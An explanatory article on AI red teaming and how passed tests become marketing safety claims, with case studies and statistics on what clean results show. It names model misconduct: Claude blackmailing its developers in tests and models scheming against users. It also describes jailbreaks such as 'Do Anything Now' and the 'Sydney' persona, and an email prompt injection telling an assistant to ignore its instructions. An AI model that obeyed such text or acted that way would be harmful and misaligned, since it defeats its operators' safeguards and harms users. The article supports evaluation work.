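# How passed AI red-team tests become marketing claims of safety

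## What an AI red-team engagement is and who sells one

Red teaming an AI system means attacking it on purpose, with permission, to find harmful or unintended behaviour. A tester might try to get an airline's chatbot to reveal another passenger's booking, or a general-purpose model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Companies that build or sell AI systems use both their own staff and hired outsiders for this work. An engagement is a single contracted piece of testing with an agreed scope, period and report. If the testers don't find the failure they were looking for, the engagement has a clean result, which the company can cite to customers, regulators and the public as a sign of safety.

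*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency began using red teams to test classified computer systems in the 1980s, and commercial security firms later adopted the practice.

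AI developers borrowed the term "red-teaming" from the security industry and came to use it more loosely. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models, mostly by typing prompts. They were looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards (measures meant to stop harmful use or behaviour, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its answers). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later noted that some experts considered the exercise closer to stress-testing software than to imitating an intruder.

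### How red teaming differs from its neighbours

Five other kinds of check are easy to confuse with red teaming.

| Kind of check | Who attacks | What the parties fix in advance | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Chosen testers, who play an adversary or sometimes an ordinary user | The system, the harms, the access and usually the time; testers choose their attacks as they go | Examples of failures, with the steps to reproduce them |
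| Penetration test | Hired security specialists | The target computers, the permitted techniques, the dates | A list of weaknesses, usually ranked by severity |
| Bug bounty | Any outsider who accepts the terms | Which flaws count and what each one pays | Separate flaw reports, as they arrive |
| Benchmark | Nobody; a program puts a set of questions to the model | The questions and the scoring | A score that people can compare across models |
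| Audit | Nobody, necessarily; auditors examine evidence | The claims or criteria to check | A judgement on whether the evidence supports them |
| Certification | Nobody; an accredited body checks conformity | A published standard | A certificate |

Red teaming is hardest to distinguish from penetration testing. In ordinary computer security, a penetration tester looks for ways into a system, while a red team models a particular adversary and may also try phishing emails or the back door of the building. Majumdar and colleagues want AI red teaming to stay similarly broad and include the organisation around the model. *AI security testing*, a guide from OWASP, a nonprofit that writes widely used security guidance, treats conventional penetration testing and attacks on the model as separate jobs. An AI product may well need both, since a specialist in login pages won't necessarily know how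 to write a jailbreak.

Unlike a red team, a benchmark can measure only harms that somebody has already defined. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) makes this point from the experience of Microsoft's internal red team. In one operation, the team jailbroke a language model, briefed it on persuasion techniques and connected it to speech software to see whether the system could run a telephone scam by itself. A fixed list of typed questions doesn't test for that kind of risk.

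Red teaming can supply evidence for an audit, but it is a poor substitute for one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as verifying a leading developer's claims with access to non-public information. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites an older warning that people who mistake a red-team exercise for an audit may share less about possible weaknesses. Certification is even less like red teaming. The testing company Advai (2025) describes a new international standard, ISO 42006, for the accredited bodies that certify AI management systems, meaning a company's procedures for handling AI risk. A company could hold such a certificate and still sell a chatbot that is vulnerable to a simple jailbreak.

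### One engagement, step by step

Suppose an airline is about to release a chatbot that can look up and change bookings, and hires a red-team firm to attack it first.

The testers first set the scope: the system version, access, harms and methods that the engagement covers. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with the possible damage and working backwards. For the airline, that damage might be a leaked passport number or a stranger's cancelled flight, and the testers then list the ways an attacker could cause it. They also consider what the model can do. Microsoft's testers would think it a waste to hide instructions in base64, a way of encoding text, if the target is a small model that cannot decode it.

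The client and the testers then agree on a contract and rules of engagement, which give the testers written permission for work that could otherwise be a crime. These documents also set out what the testers may touch, whether live customer data is off limits, whom to call if something breaks, and who may publish the findings.

The parties then agree on how much access the testers will have. With black-box access, testers can only enter prompts and read the responses, as a customer would. With white-box access, they can also inspect the system's internals, including the source code and the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as a written description of the filters or a copy of the model with some safeguards turned off. Feffer and colleagues found that even expert teams most often worked through a programming interface,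 though developers sometimes gave them a version without safeguards.

The time box is the fixed number of hours or days after which testing stops, whatever the testers have found. Its length varies widely. In the cases that Feffer and colleagues studied, crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers described red teaming that lasted six or seven months before release. OpenAI reported in its answers for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside red teamers had several months with successive versions of GPT-4o. Short time boxes also affect which harms testers look for. Some crowdworkers kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

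The testers write up each finding so that others can repeat it. Microsoft's team records the system, the person the tester was imitating, the technique, the weakness and the impact. In one of its examples, a scammer emails a victim whose AI assistant summarises the inbox. The scammer hides text in the email instructing the assistant to ignore its instructions and show a malicious link. Because a language model can respond differently to the same input each time, testers often add an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed in a given test.

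The people who fix the problems are usually not the ones who found them. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. The testers may then return to repeat the attacks that worked. This retest is much smaller than the original search. It can show that the airline has closed the holes on the list, but it provides little evidence about holes that nobody found. Majumdar and colleagues add that someone should check whether the fixes have caused new problems, and they regard red teaming without this follow-up as performance.

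An engagement normally produces two documents. The full report contains the scope, the methods, every finding and the state of the repairs. It goes to the client's security, product and legal staff, and sometimes to a large customer or a regulator under a promise of confidentiality. The attestation letter is a short statement by the tester, meant for customers, that a test took place. It typically gives the system's name and the test dates but leaves out the attacks. An airline passenger would probably see neither document, only a sentence on a website. The large AI developers publish a rough equivalent of the letter, called a system card, alongside a new model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys developers on their safety practices, that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

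### Who does the testing

Specialist start-ups such as Haize Labs and Gray Swan are paid to attack language models. Governance platforms such as Holistic AI sell software that helps companies keep track of their AI systems and legal obligations, and offer testing as part of the package. Established security vendors have also entered the market, including HackerOne, which became known for running bug bounties and now sells AI red teaming. Some sellers also offer repairs or protective software, so they can profit from more than the test itself.

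The quality of what vendors sell varies. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* is a guide intended partly to help buyers tell serious testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings. Help Net Security's February 2026 article on the guide, *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, lists warning signs that include stock jailbreaks passed off as original work and promises of one-click testing or complete coverage. Better vendors produce new, reproducible findings and have a person verify the serious ones. The article also says many buyers struggle to tell better vendors from worse ones. A customer who has only the attestation letter has even less information to judge by than the buyer.

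Developers of the most capable models also turn to a small group of research organisations, several of them nonprofits. METR measures how much AI agents can do on their own, and Apollo Research looks for models that scheme against their users or developers. FAR.AI, another nonprofit, combines safety research with red teaming. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as its first embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer's premises or systems. Such groups also do work that is not red teaming. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, counts adversarial testing as one way of checking a developer's conclusions by independent methods. It distinguishes these independent checks from re-running the developer's own tests and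 from providing the developer with expertise.

Government institutes also test models, though they don't sell the service, mainly the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that UK AISI's red teamers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning one that works across many different requests. It got the model to produce forbidden cyberattack material across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. The testers had used OpenAI's own coding agent to build a tool that carried the jailbreak from one turn of the conversation to the next.

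### The charge of security theater, and what has changed since

In 2024 Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined six public cases of AI red-teaming: exercises on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two generations of Anthropic's Claude, plus the DEF CON event. They also sorted 104 research papers by kind of harm and method of attack.

They found that red-teaming practices varied widely. Some developers ran a single round and others ran many. Goals ranged from specific national-security risks to, more commonly, "harmful" behaviour in general. There was no standard for what developers should disclose. The public could see specific examples of bad behaviour in only half of the cases, and only one developer released its full set of 38,961 attacks. Among the papers, 69 dealt solely with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, while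 19 dealt solely with harms that nearly everyone would recognise, such as leaking private data.

Testers found problematic behaviour in all six cases, so none was a clean "pass", but no developer decided against release. Developers also often described their repairs in too little detail for an outsider to judge whether the problems had gone away.

The phrase "security theater" refers to measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues apply it narrowly, to the habit of offering vaguely defined red teaming as the answer to every worry a regulator might have. They think red teaming itself is useful, and they note that in every case they studied, it exposed behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it as little more than structured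 testing to find flaws. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited to six cases, all from public documents, and that the companies may do more in private. The evidence is also old for this field.

Definitions have moved slowly since then. At a workshop in December 2024, testers from universities, government and industry acknowledged that red teaming still had no best practices (CSET, 2025). CSET advised treating a result as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions", since a red team can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. In April 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a project on AI red teaming that is meant to cover terminology, planning and reporting. In August 2026, the German standards institute DIN's page for the project, *Artificial intelligence*, still listed it as an approved work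 item, an early stage. Indiplomacy (2026) reported that Singapore proposed a companion document on benchmarking and red teaming in April 2026, which ISO lists as a working group's draft.

A European standard already calls for security testing before release and encourages independent testers, according to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*. Companies that follow it have to test even though people have not yet fully agreed on what a red-team test must contain.

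Reporting has progressed further, mostly through documents that developers wrote. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to state which claim they were testing and exactly which system they tested, including its tools and safeguards. They should also report their budget of time, attempts and money, the methods they used to draw out the behaviour, and how they checked for misleading results. Much of this matches a list of questions that Feffer and colleagues drew up two years earlier. Their list also covered who would see the report, who was responsible for the repairs and who would hold that person to account. OpenAI's recommendations for reports, which are voluntary, leave those questions out.

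### What counts as a safety claim

OpenAI published a definition of a safety claim on 22 September 2026, in a document on what it wants from outside assessors. As Constantin (2026) summarises it in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, a safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that bears on its safety and that evidence can test. Whoever makes the claim has to state which risks it covers, the conditions under which it holds, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case joins several such claims in a single argument that the company is managing the risks of some activity adequately.

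OpenAI commissions tests of its own products, but its definition is demanding. The Frontier Model Forum gives "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development" as an example of a specific safety claim. The claim names a risk but omits the conditions (which version, which safeguards, which users) and any assumptions or limits, so it is incomplete by OpenAI's standard.

A better claim from the airline might be that a person with an ordinary customer account cannot get the current version of the chatbot, with its output filter on, to reveal another passenger's booking. The airline would add that it assumes the attacker has no staff login, and that the claim excludes bookings made through travel agents. A tester who extracts one stranger's booking under those conditions has refuted the claim. "Our chatbot is safe" is much harder to refute because the airline hasn't said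 what it is safe from.

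## How a clean test result becomes a claim of safety

Safety-washing is presenting safety work so that a system or company appears safer than the evidence supports. The work can be real, and every sentence about it can be true. For example, an airline might truthfully announce that independent experts attacked its chatbot for two weeks and could not extract a single booking. If the airline leaves out that the experts attacked last year's version, passengers will think the current one was tested.

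The term "safety-washing" is modeled on "greenwashing", which the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in the 1980s. His example was hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake and saved money on laundry. "Humanewashing" is the equivalent for animal products, such as putting a picture of a rustic farm on a carton of factory-farmed eggs. "Safety-washing" spread through online forums on AI safety from 2022, though one participant remembered hearing it in AI ethics circles in 2018. Some machine-learning researchers use it more narrowly, to mean passing off a gain in a model's general ability as a gain in safety.

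"AI washing" is a different complaint, about exaggerating the AI itself. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) gives the example of a service advertised as fully autonomous that relies on human staff. Like greenwashing, AI washing works because customers can't easily check the claim.

The comparison with greenwashing is weak in one respect: outsiders can measure a factory's emissions, but people who work on AI disagree about what making it safe would involve. Some of them worry that people will use the term "safety-washing" to attack anyone who prefers a different approach. It is therefore better to apply the term to particular statements, which can be compared with evidence, than to whole companies.

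Lying is easier to identify. If the testers' report records two stolen bookings and the airline announces that there were none, the airline has said something it knows to be false. Vague praise, such as "Passenger safety is at the heart of everything we do", makes no claim that a test could contradict.

Honest overreach is much harder to tell from safety-washing. Suppose the airline's marketing manager reads "no findings", takes it to mean "no weaknesses", and writes that the chatbot cannot leak a booking. The test doesn't support that claim, but the manager believes it. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* makes a similar allowance for AI companies that exaggerate their models' abilities, because those abilities are difficult to measure. One fair test is whether the airline corrects its website after a tester points out the gap. If it leaves the sentence up, it can no longer say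 it made an honest mistake.

### From 37 jailbreak prompts to "the most secure model yet"

In February 2025, Holistic AI, a London governance company, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet within days of its release. It reported that the model resisted all 37 jailbreak prompts and that all 237 responses in the wider test were safe. The jailbreaks were "known adversarial exploits", including "Do Anything Now", a widely copied prompt that tells a model to act as if it had no rules. An AI model classified the responses as safe or unsafe, and human experts checked the classifications.

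The report doesn't explain what the other 200 prompts were, but Holistic AI's *DeepSeek R1 Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit* (2025), the first in the same series, does. One hundred were harmful requests, many from published research collections. The other hundred were harmless questions on similar topics, which check whether a model refuses too much. If Claude was tested on the same set, as the matching totals suggest, 100 of its 237 safe responses were to harmless questions.

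Neither Holistic AI nor the press coverage named a client or a fee, so the company appears to have started and paid for the audit itself. Its *Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit Library* lists four such audits in under six weeks, covering models from DeepSeek, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Holistic AI ran the Claude test on the platform it sells, and the report ends by inviting readers to schedule a demo. With its fixed list of prompts and final score, the test was closer to a benchmark than to a contracted engagement.

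Holistic AI did include caveats. It phrased the report's title as a question, "The Most Secure Model Yet?", and limited the comparison to models it had tested "in 2025 so far". It recommended continued testing and specified that Claude ran in "Thinking Mode", in which the model reasons at length before answering. But it also told businesses that they can deploy Claude 3.7 "with confidence", which goes well beyond the test result. The test showed only that Claude resisted 37 familiar tricks, and a model that fails several per cent of the time even against tricks of that kind could still resist all 37.

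Holistic AI gave the report to Fortune magazine as an exclusive. Lazzaro (2025) kept several of the caveats in *Anthropic’s Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet*. The full headline adds that an independent audit "suggests" this. Lazzaro gave the number of jailbreak prompts, said that the exploits were already known, mentioned thinking mode, and added a warning that "security doesn't equal safety".

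The article also doesn't mention that Holistic AI was comparing Claude only with the few models it had tested that year, or that half of the 200 extra prompts were harmless. The photo caption goes further than the headline, saying research suggests that Claude "cannot be persuaded to jump its built-in guardrails". Further down, the article says Anthropic "may have the safest model", which is the step from security to safety that Lazzaro had warned about.

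Lazzaro also gets one comparison backwards, giving unsafe-response rates of 2% for OpenAI's o1 and 11% for DeepSeek R1 on the 200 extra prompts. In Holistic AI's figures, those are the rates for all 237 prompts. R1 gave 27 unsafe responses, 25 of them to jailbreak prompts, which leaves 2 among the other 200. All 5 of o1's unsafe responses came from those 200. R1 was far easier to jailbreak than o1, but it did slightly better on the extra prompts.

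The claim became stronger as others repeated it. *Is Claude 3.7 Sonnet jailbreak proof?* (2025), Best of AI's short summary of the Fortune story, says the model was "deemed the most secure AI model to date" and credits Anthropic's commitment to security. Holistic AI then used Fortune's coverage of its own report to promote itself, reposting the headline on its site in *Anthropic’s Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* (2025), above an advertisement for "Enterprise AI Governance That Actually Works".

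Anthropic does not appear to have used the result in its publicity. Earlier that February, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had said that, as far as the company knew, no deep-learning model in production was fully robust to such attacks.

### Other tests of the same model

Two other security vendors tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got much worse results. Lakera's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet Risk Report* (2025) gave it a risk score of 31.54 out of 100, where 0 means every attack failed and 100 means every attack succeeded. Promptfoo's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* (2025) reported an average pass rate of 79.9%.

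| Tester | Set-up | Attacks | What counts as a failure | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic AI | Thinking mode on | 37 known jailbreaks, plus 200 other prompts | A response that reviewers class as unsafe | 100% jailbreak resistance |
| Lakera | The model has a job, such as customer service | Open and hidden attempts to pull it off the job | The attacker gets what they wanted, harmful or not | Risk score of 31.54 out of 100 |
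| Promptfoo | Thinking mode off | Over 1,600 probes in 39 categories | A response that fails the category's test | 79.9% average pass rate |

Lakera's definition of failure is the most unusual. In its example, an operator has told a chatbot to discuss only financial services, and an attack succeeds if it gets the chatbot to write a haiku about chemistry. The haiku is harmless, but the attacker has overridden the operator's instructions and might use the same trick for something worse. On Lakera's scale, where 0 is the best possible score, Claude scored 56.7 on direct attempts of this kind, 54.0 on attempts to extract its hidden instructions, and 0 when attackers planted text meant to make it refuse legitimate work.

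Promptfoo's average combines results from very different tests. Claude passed 91% of the probes about chemical and biological weapons, 89% of those about profanity, and 60% of those using methods from Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker. A buyer who cares about weapons can't learn much from the average. The report also mistakenly includes sample failures that, according to its own caption, came from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rather than Claude.

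All three results could be correct. Lakera's score is a weighted average across types of attack, so subtracting it from 100 doesn't show that Claude resisted 68% of attacks. "Most secure" is a relative claim, but readers can easily take it as an absolute one. Lakera ranked Claude second of the 14 models it assessed, which fits the relative claim that Claude was among the harder models to attack. Claude's scores on direct attacks don't fit the absolute claim that nobody could talk it past its guardrails.

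The cost of a successful attack might be harder to misread than a test score. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A price encourages readers to consider who could afford it, whereas a score of 100% seems to settle the matter.

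Holistic AI's next audit, *ChatGPT 4.5 Jailbreaking & Red Teaming Analysis* (March 2025), reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 resisted 36 of the 37 jailbreaks, or 97.3%. The one that worked told the model to become "Sydney", an AI without restrictions. GPT-4.5 replied that it was Sydney and asked what was on the user's mind. It revealed nothing dangerous, but Holistic AI counted the response as a failure because the model should not have adopted the persona. A more lenient marker would have given GPT-4.5 the same perfect score as Claude.

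Holistic AI shared this audit first with the news site Axios. In *Testing GPT-4.5's security*, Axios described the Sydney exchange and gave the numbers of prompts. It also mentioned OpenAI's promise that the new model would be safer, and said such promises "appear to be holding up". A set of 237 prompts is thin evidence for that. Holistic AI went further, telling cost-conscious buyers that other models were "just as safe" and cheaper.

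### What "red-teamed", "withstood", "passed" and "certified" assert

The words a company can use to advertise a test commit it to different things. The table lists these words from weakest to strongest, with "safe" added for comparison.

| Word | What it asserts | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teamed | Somebody attacked the system | The attacks worked |
| Withstood | The attacks in this test failed | Other attacks work |
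| Passed | The result met a threshold | The threshold was low, or allowed some failures |
| Certified | A certifier vouches that the system meets a written standard | The customer uses a version or feature that the certificate doesn't cover |
| Safe | The system won't fail seriously in use | Only minor failures |

It is debatable whether "withstood" or "passed" is the stronger claim. "Withstood" means that no attack in the test succeeded, while a system can pass with some failures. But "passed" also implies that the result was good enough, which is what a buyer wants to hear.

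Microsoft used the weakest of these claims on 29 January 2025, when it began offering DeepSeek R1 to its cloud customers. Its announcement, *DeepSeek R1 is now available*, says under a heading about trustworthy AI that the model "has undergone rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations", but gives no results. Xinhua's *Microsoft brings DeepSeek to its cloud* (2025) repeated the statement as news. Two days after the announcement, Cisco and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania published their own test, in which the model blocked none of 50 harmful prompts from a public dataset (Fortune, 2025).

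Microsoft's sentence was still true, because a model can be red teamed and do badly. Microsoft also put a content filter in front of the model by default, so Cisco's result doesn't apply directly to Microsoft's product. But a customer who took "rigorous red teaming" as good news had no results to support that.

Readers also can't tell from the word how much work went into a test. Promptfoo says its *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* took about 30 minutes on a laptop. In the essay *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, a developer of testing tools at Giskard complains that the label often disguises shallow work and admits to having marketed automated tools under it.

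An unusually well-documented example of "withstood" comes from the same February 2025 post, in which Anthropic announced that a prototype set of filters had been "robust to thousands of hours of human red teaming". Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get the guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000, and nobody succeeded. Anthropic also disclosed that this prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so it was impractical to deploy.

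Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. On the last two days, four of the 339 participants got through all eight, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The company reported this on the same page and paid the four a total of $55,000. It pointed out that the demo gave attackers instant feedback, which a real criminal would lack. The original claim remained true of the original test, and because Anthropic had stated the conditions, readers could see how the two results differed.

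In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents (software that talks to customers and can act on their requests), wrote that its agents had gone through 5,835 tests, "confirming their robustness for enterprise deployment". It didn't say how many they passed. The tests were part of AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents from a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Three months later, Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced that the same certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in high-stakes work. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, a page that sells the certification, promises a way to show that agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough".

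An AIUC-1 certificate supports a narrower claim than safety. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to treat the report behind the certificate as useful evidence that somebody tested the controls specific to AI agents. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so each vendor decides what counts as one and which of its agents to submit. Buyers should therefore ask which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered. Zeltser adds that paperwork alone can satisfy some of the standard's safety requirements.

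According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC also helps applicants before testing them. It looks for gaps and works with the company to close them, then runs its technical tests before the final audit. Fixing problems first is good security practice, but it also makes a pass the expected result, so a buyer learns less from the pass itself than from the list of what needed fixing.

Testers have their own reasons to make strong claims about a client's safety. Amazon hired the security company now called Alice to attack its Nova Premier model before release. On its sales page, Alice says the results "positioned Nova as safer than its competitors".

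### Whether developers' reports support their conclusions

The large developers publish far more about their tests than a typical vendor does. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) lists public trust among the benefits of these reports, since they provide evidence for safety claims. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued that they mostly fail to provide that evidence. He examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on whether their models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model looks safe in tests like these when it does badly, so a weak test makes it look safer.

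Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that the companies don't explain how they get from scores to conclusions. OpenAI reported four biology tests for its o3 model. On three of them o3 matched or clearly beat human experts, and on the fourth it scored close to the maximum. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its threshold for high risk, although "on the cusp", and didn't say what result would have put o3 above it. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant.

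The second complaint is about elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although METR had already got 0.51 from the previous model. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyberattack tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's model still turned out not to be dangerous, but Meta had ruled out the danger based on tests that couldn't have detected it.

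The argument about missing explanations is the stronger of the two because anyone can check it by reading the reports. Stein-Perlman calls the elicitation examples cherry-picked, since the public information doesn't allow a systematic comparison. The examples also all concern models long since replaced.

None of the companies seems to have replied publicly. Anthropic had already noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, without saying why. In an online discussion of the post, a reader complained that Anthropic had also said too little about tests in which Claude blackmailed its developers. Stein-Perlman answered that the post was about dangerous abilities because the companies say their safety conclusions rest on those. OpenAI's 2026 definition of a safety claim would address part of the criticism, since it requires a company to state its assumptions and limits. Stein-Perlman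 also wanted companies to say which results would change their minds.

### The four premises between "passed" and "safe"

A company that goes from "the testers found nothing" to "our product is safe" is relying on an argument that it rarely writes out. The argument needs four premises:

1. The search would have found a serious failure if there had been one.
2. The system tested is the one in use.
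3. The testers were free to report badly.
4. Bad results would have reached the public.

If all four hold, it is reasonable to conclude that the system people use has no serious failure of the kind the testers looked for. This does not establish that the system is safe, because the testers may not have looked for every kind of failure that matters.

Any one of the premises can fail while the others hold. The airline's testers might have tried only old jailbreaks. The airline might have switched to a cheaper model a week after a thorough test. The testers might have found a leak and described it as a minor observation because they hoped for another contract. Or the airline might have hired three firms and quoted only the one that found nothing.

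Weaknesses in the premises also add up. Suppose the chatbot in use has a serious flaw. A passenger will hear of it only if the tested version has the same flaw, the testers find it, they report it plainly, and the airline allows the finding to become public. If each step has an 80% chance (an invented figure), given that the earlier ones happened, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. More often than not, the passenger would hear nothing of the flaw, so four fairly plausible premises can still make a weak argument.

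Readers usually can't estimate these chances for themselves. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most AI evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' background, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Access affects how well the testers could search, and conflicts of interest affect how freely they could report.

Holistic AI's audit of Claude does well on the last two premises. The company apparently had no client to please, and it published terrible results for Grok-3 and DeepSeek R1 in the same month, though alarming results can also help sell governance software. The audit is weak on the first two premises, because its 37 jailbreaks were all of known types and it tested Claude only in thinking mode, which customers could leave off. Fortune's headline was probably right to call the audit "independent", but that doesn't make up for how narrow the testing was.

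## What finding nothing in a fixed time shows

The first premise is that the search would have found a serious failure if there had been one. If a tester gets the airline's chatbot to reveal a stranger's booking, and a colleague repeats the attack with the same result, they have shown that the chatbot can leak bookings, however many other attacks it resists. A clean result only limits how common failures can be, without ruling them out, and the limit depends on how much searching the testers did.

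The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, described a confirmed failure in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). In spring 2026, GAO staff secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four produced feasible attack plans, each in less than 12 hours. Two plans were for bombings meant to cause mass casualties, and two were for attacks on the electrical grid. The safeguards responded by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the staff got around them with common methods. The staff then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

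All four platforms failed their tests, which refutes any claim that these products could not help someone plan an attack. The tests don't show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed, and GAO notes that the time needed can vary with the topic and the user's experience. GAO also says the information wasn't new, although the platforms turned it into plans within hours rather than weeks or months. The tests don't rank the platforms either. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO chose the four most used platforms, randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios, and labeled the results with letters instead of names.

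### What 37 clean attempts rule out

When testers find nothing, a little probability gives the limit. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of breaking the system, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

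p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The equation then reduces to np ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3/n.

Holistic AI's audit of Claude 3.7 Sonnet included 37 jailbreak attempts, all of which failed. The 95% upper limit on the success rate of such attempts is therefore about 7.8%, or 8.1% by the rule of three, so at that confidence level the audit doesn't rule out a model that fails on one attempt in 13. A model that fails on 5% of attempts would resist all 37 about 15% of the time, and one that fails on 1% would do so about 69% of the time.

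| Clean attempts | 95% upper limit on the break rate | Chance that a system with a 1% break rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 90% |
| 37 | 7.8% | 69% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Under 0.01% |

A tester therefore needs about 300 clean attempts to bring the limit down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%.

Under the formula, a true rate above 7.8% would rarely produce a result this clean. This doesn't mean that the true rate is 95% likely to be below 7.8%, because that probability also depends on what there was reason to expect before the test.

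### Small rates under repeated attack

A break rate of 1% per attempt can still leave a high risk of a break, because an attacker whose first prompt fails can send another. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one break in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Gray Swan publishes current estimates of p, the chance of a break within one attempt, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The company attacks each new model with single prompts and longer conversations that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. The table shows the formula's results for two models that the company tested in November 2026.

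| Model and subject | One attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25% | 77% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 44% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 47% | 96% |

If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of succeeding, an attacker has about even odds of at least one break in 50 tries. Yet a system with that rate would pass a 37-attempt test about 59% of the time. If 200 passengers a day each tried once to trick the airline's chatbot and 1.4% succeeded, the chatbot would leak about three bookings a day.

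Large public contests show how often attacks succeed over many attempts. In spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025) and UK AISI ran a month-long challenge on 22 models that could act as agents. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. In an arena that Gray Swan reported in March 2026, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, an average of roughly 21,000 per model. At least one attack succeeded against every model. In the company's November 2026 contest, participants broke the toughest of 24 models on only 0.3% of attempts. That is a good result, but at that rate an attacker would still have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 independent attempts.

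### The same limit, counted in hours

Long engagements are easier to measure in hours than in attempts. If testers find breaks at an average rate of r per hour, the chance that they find none in T hours is e^(−rT). If they do find none, the 95% upper limit on r is about 3/T. Two people working full-time for two weeks put in about 160 hours. If a system yields one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, they would find none about 85% of the time.

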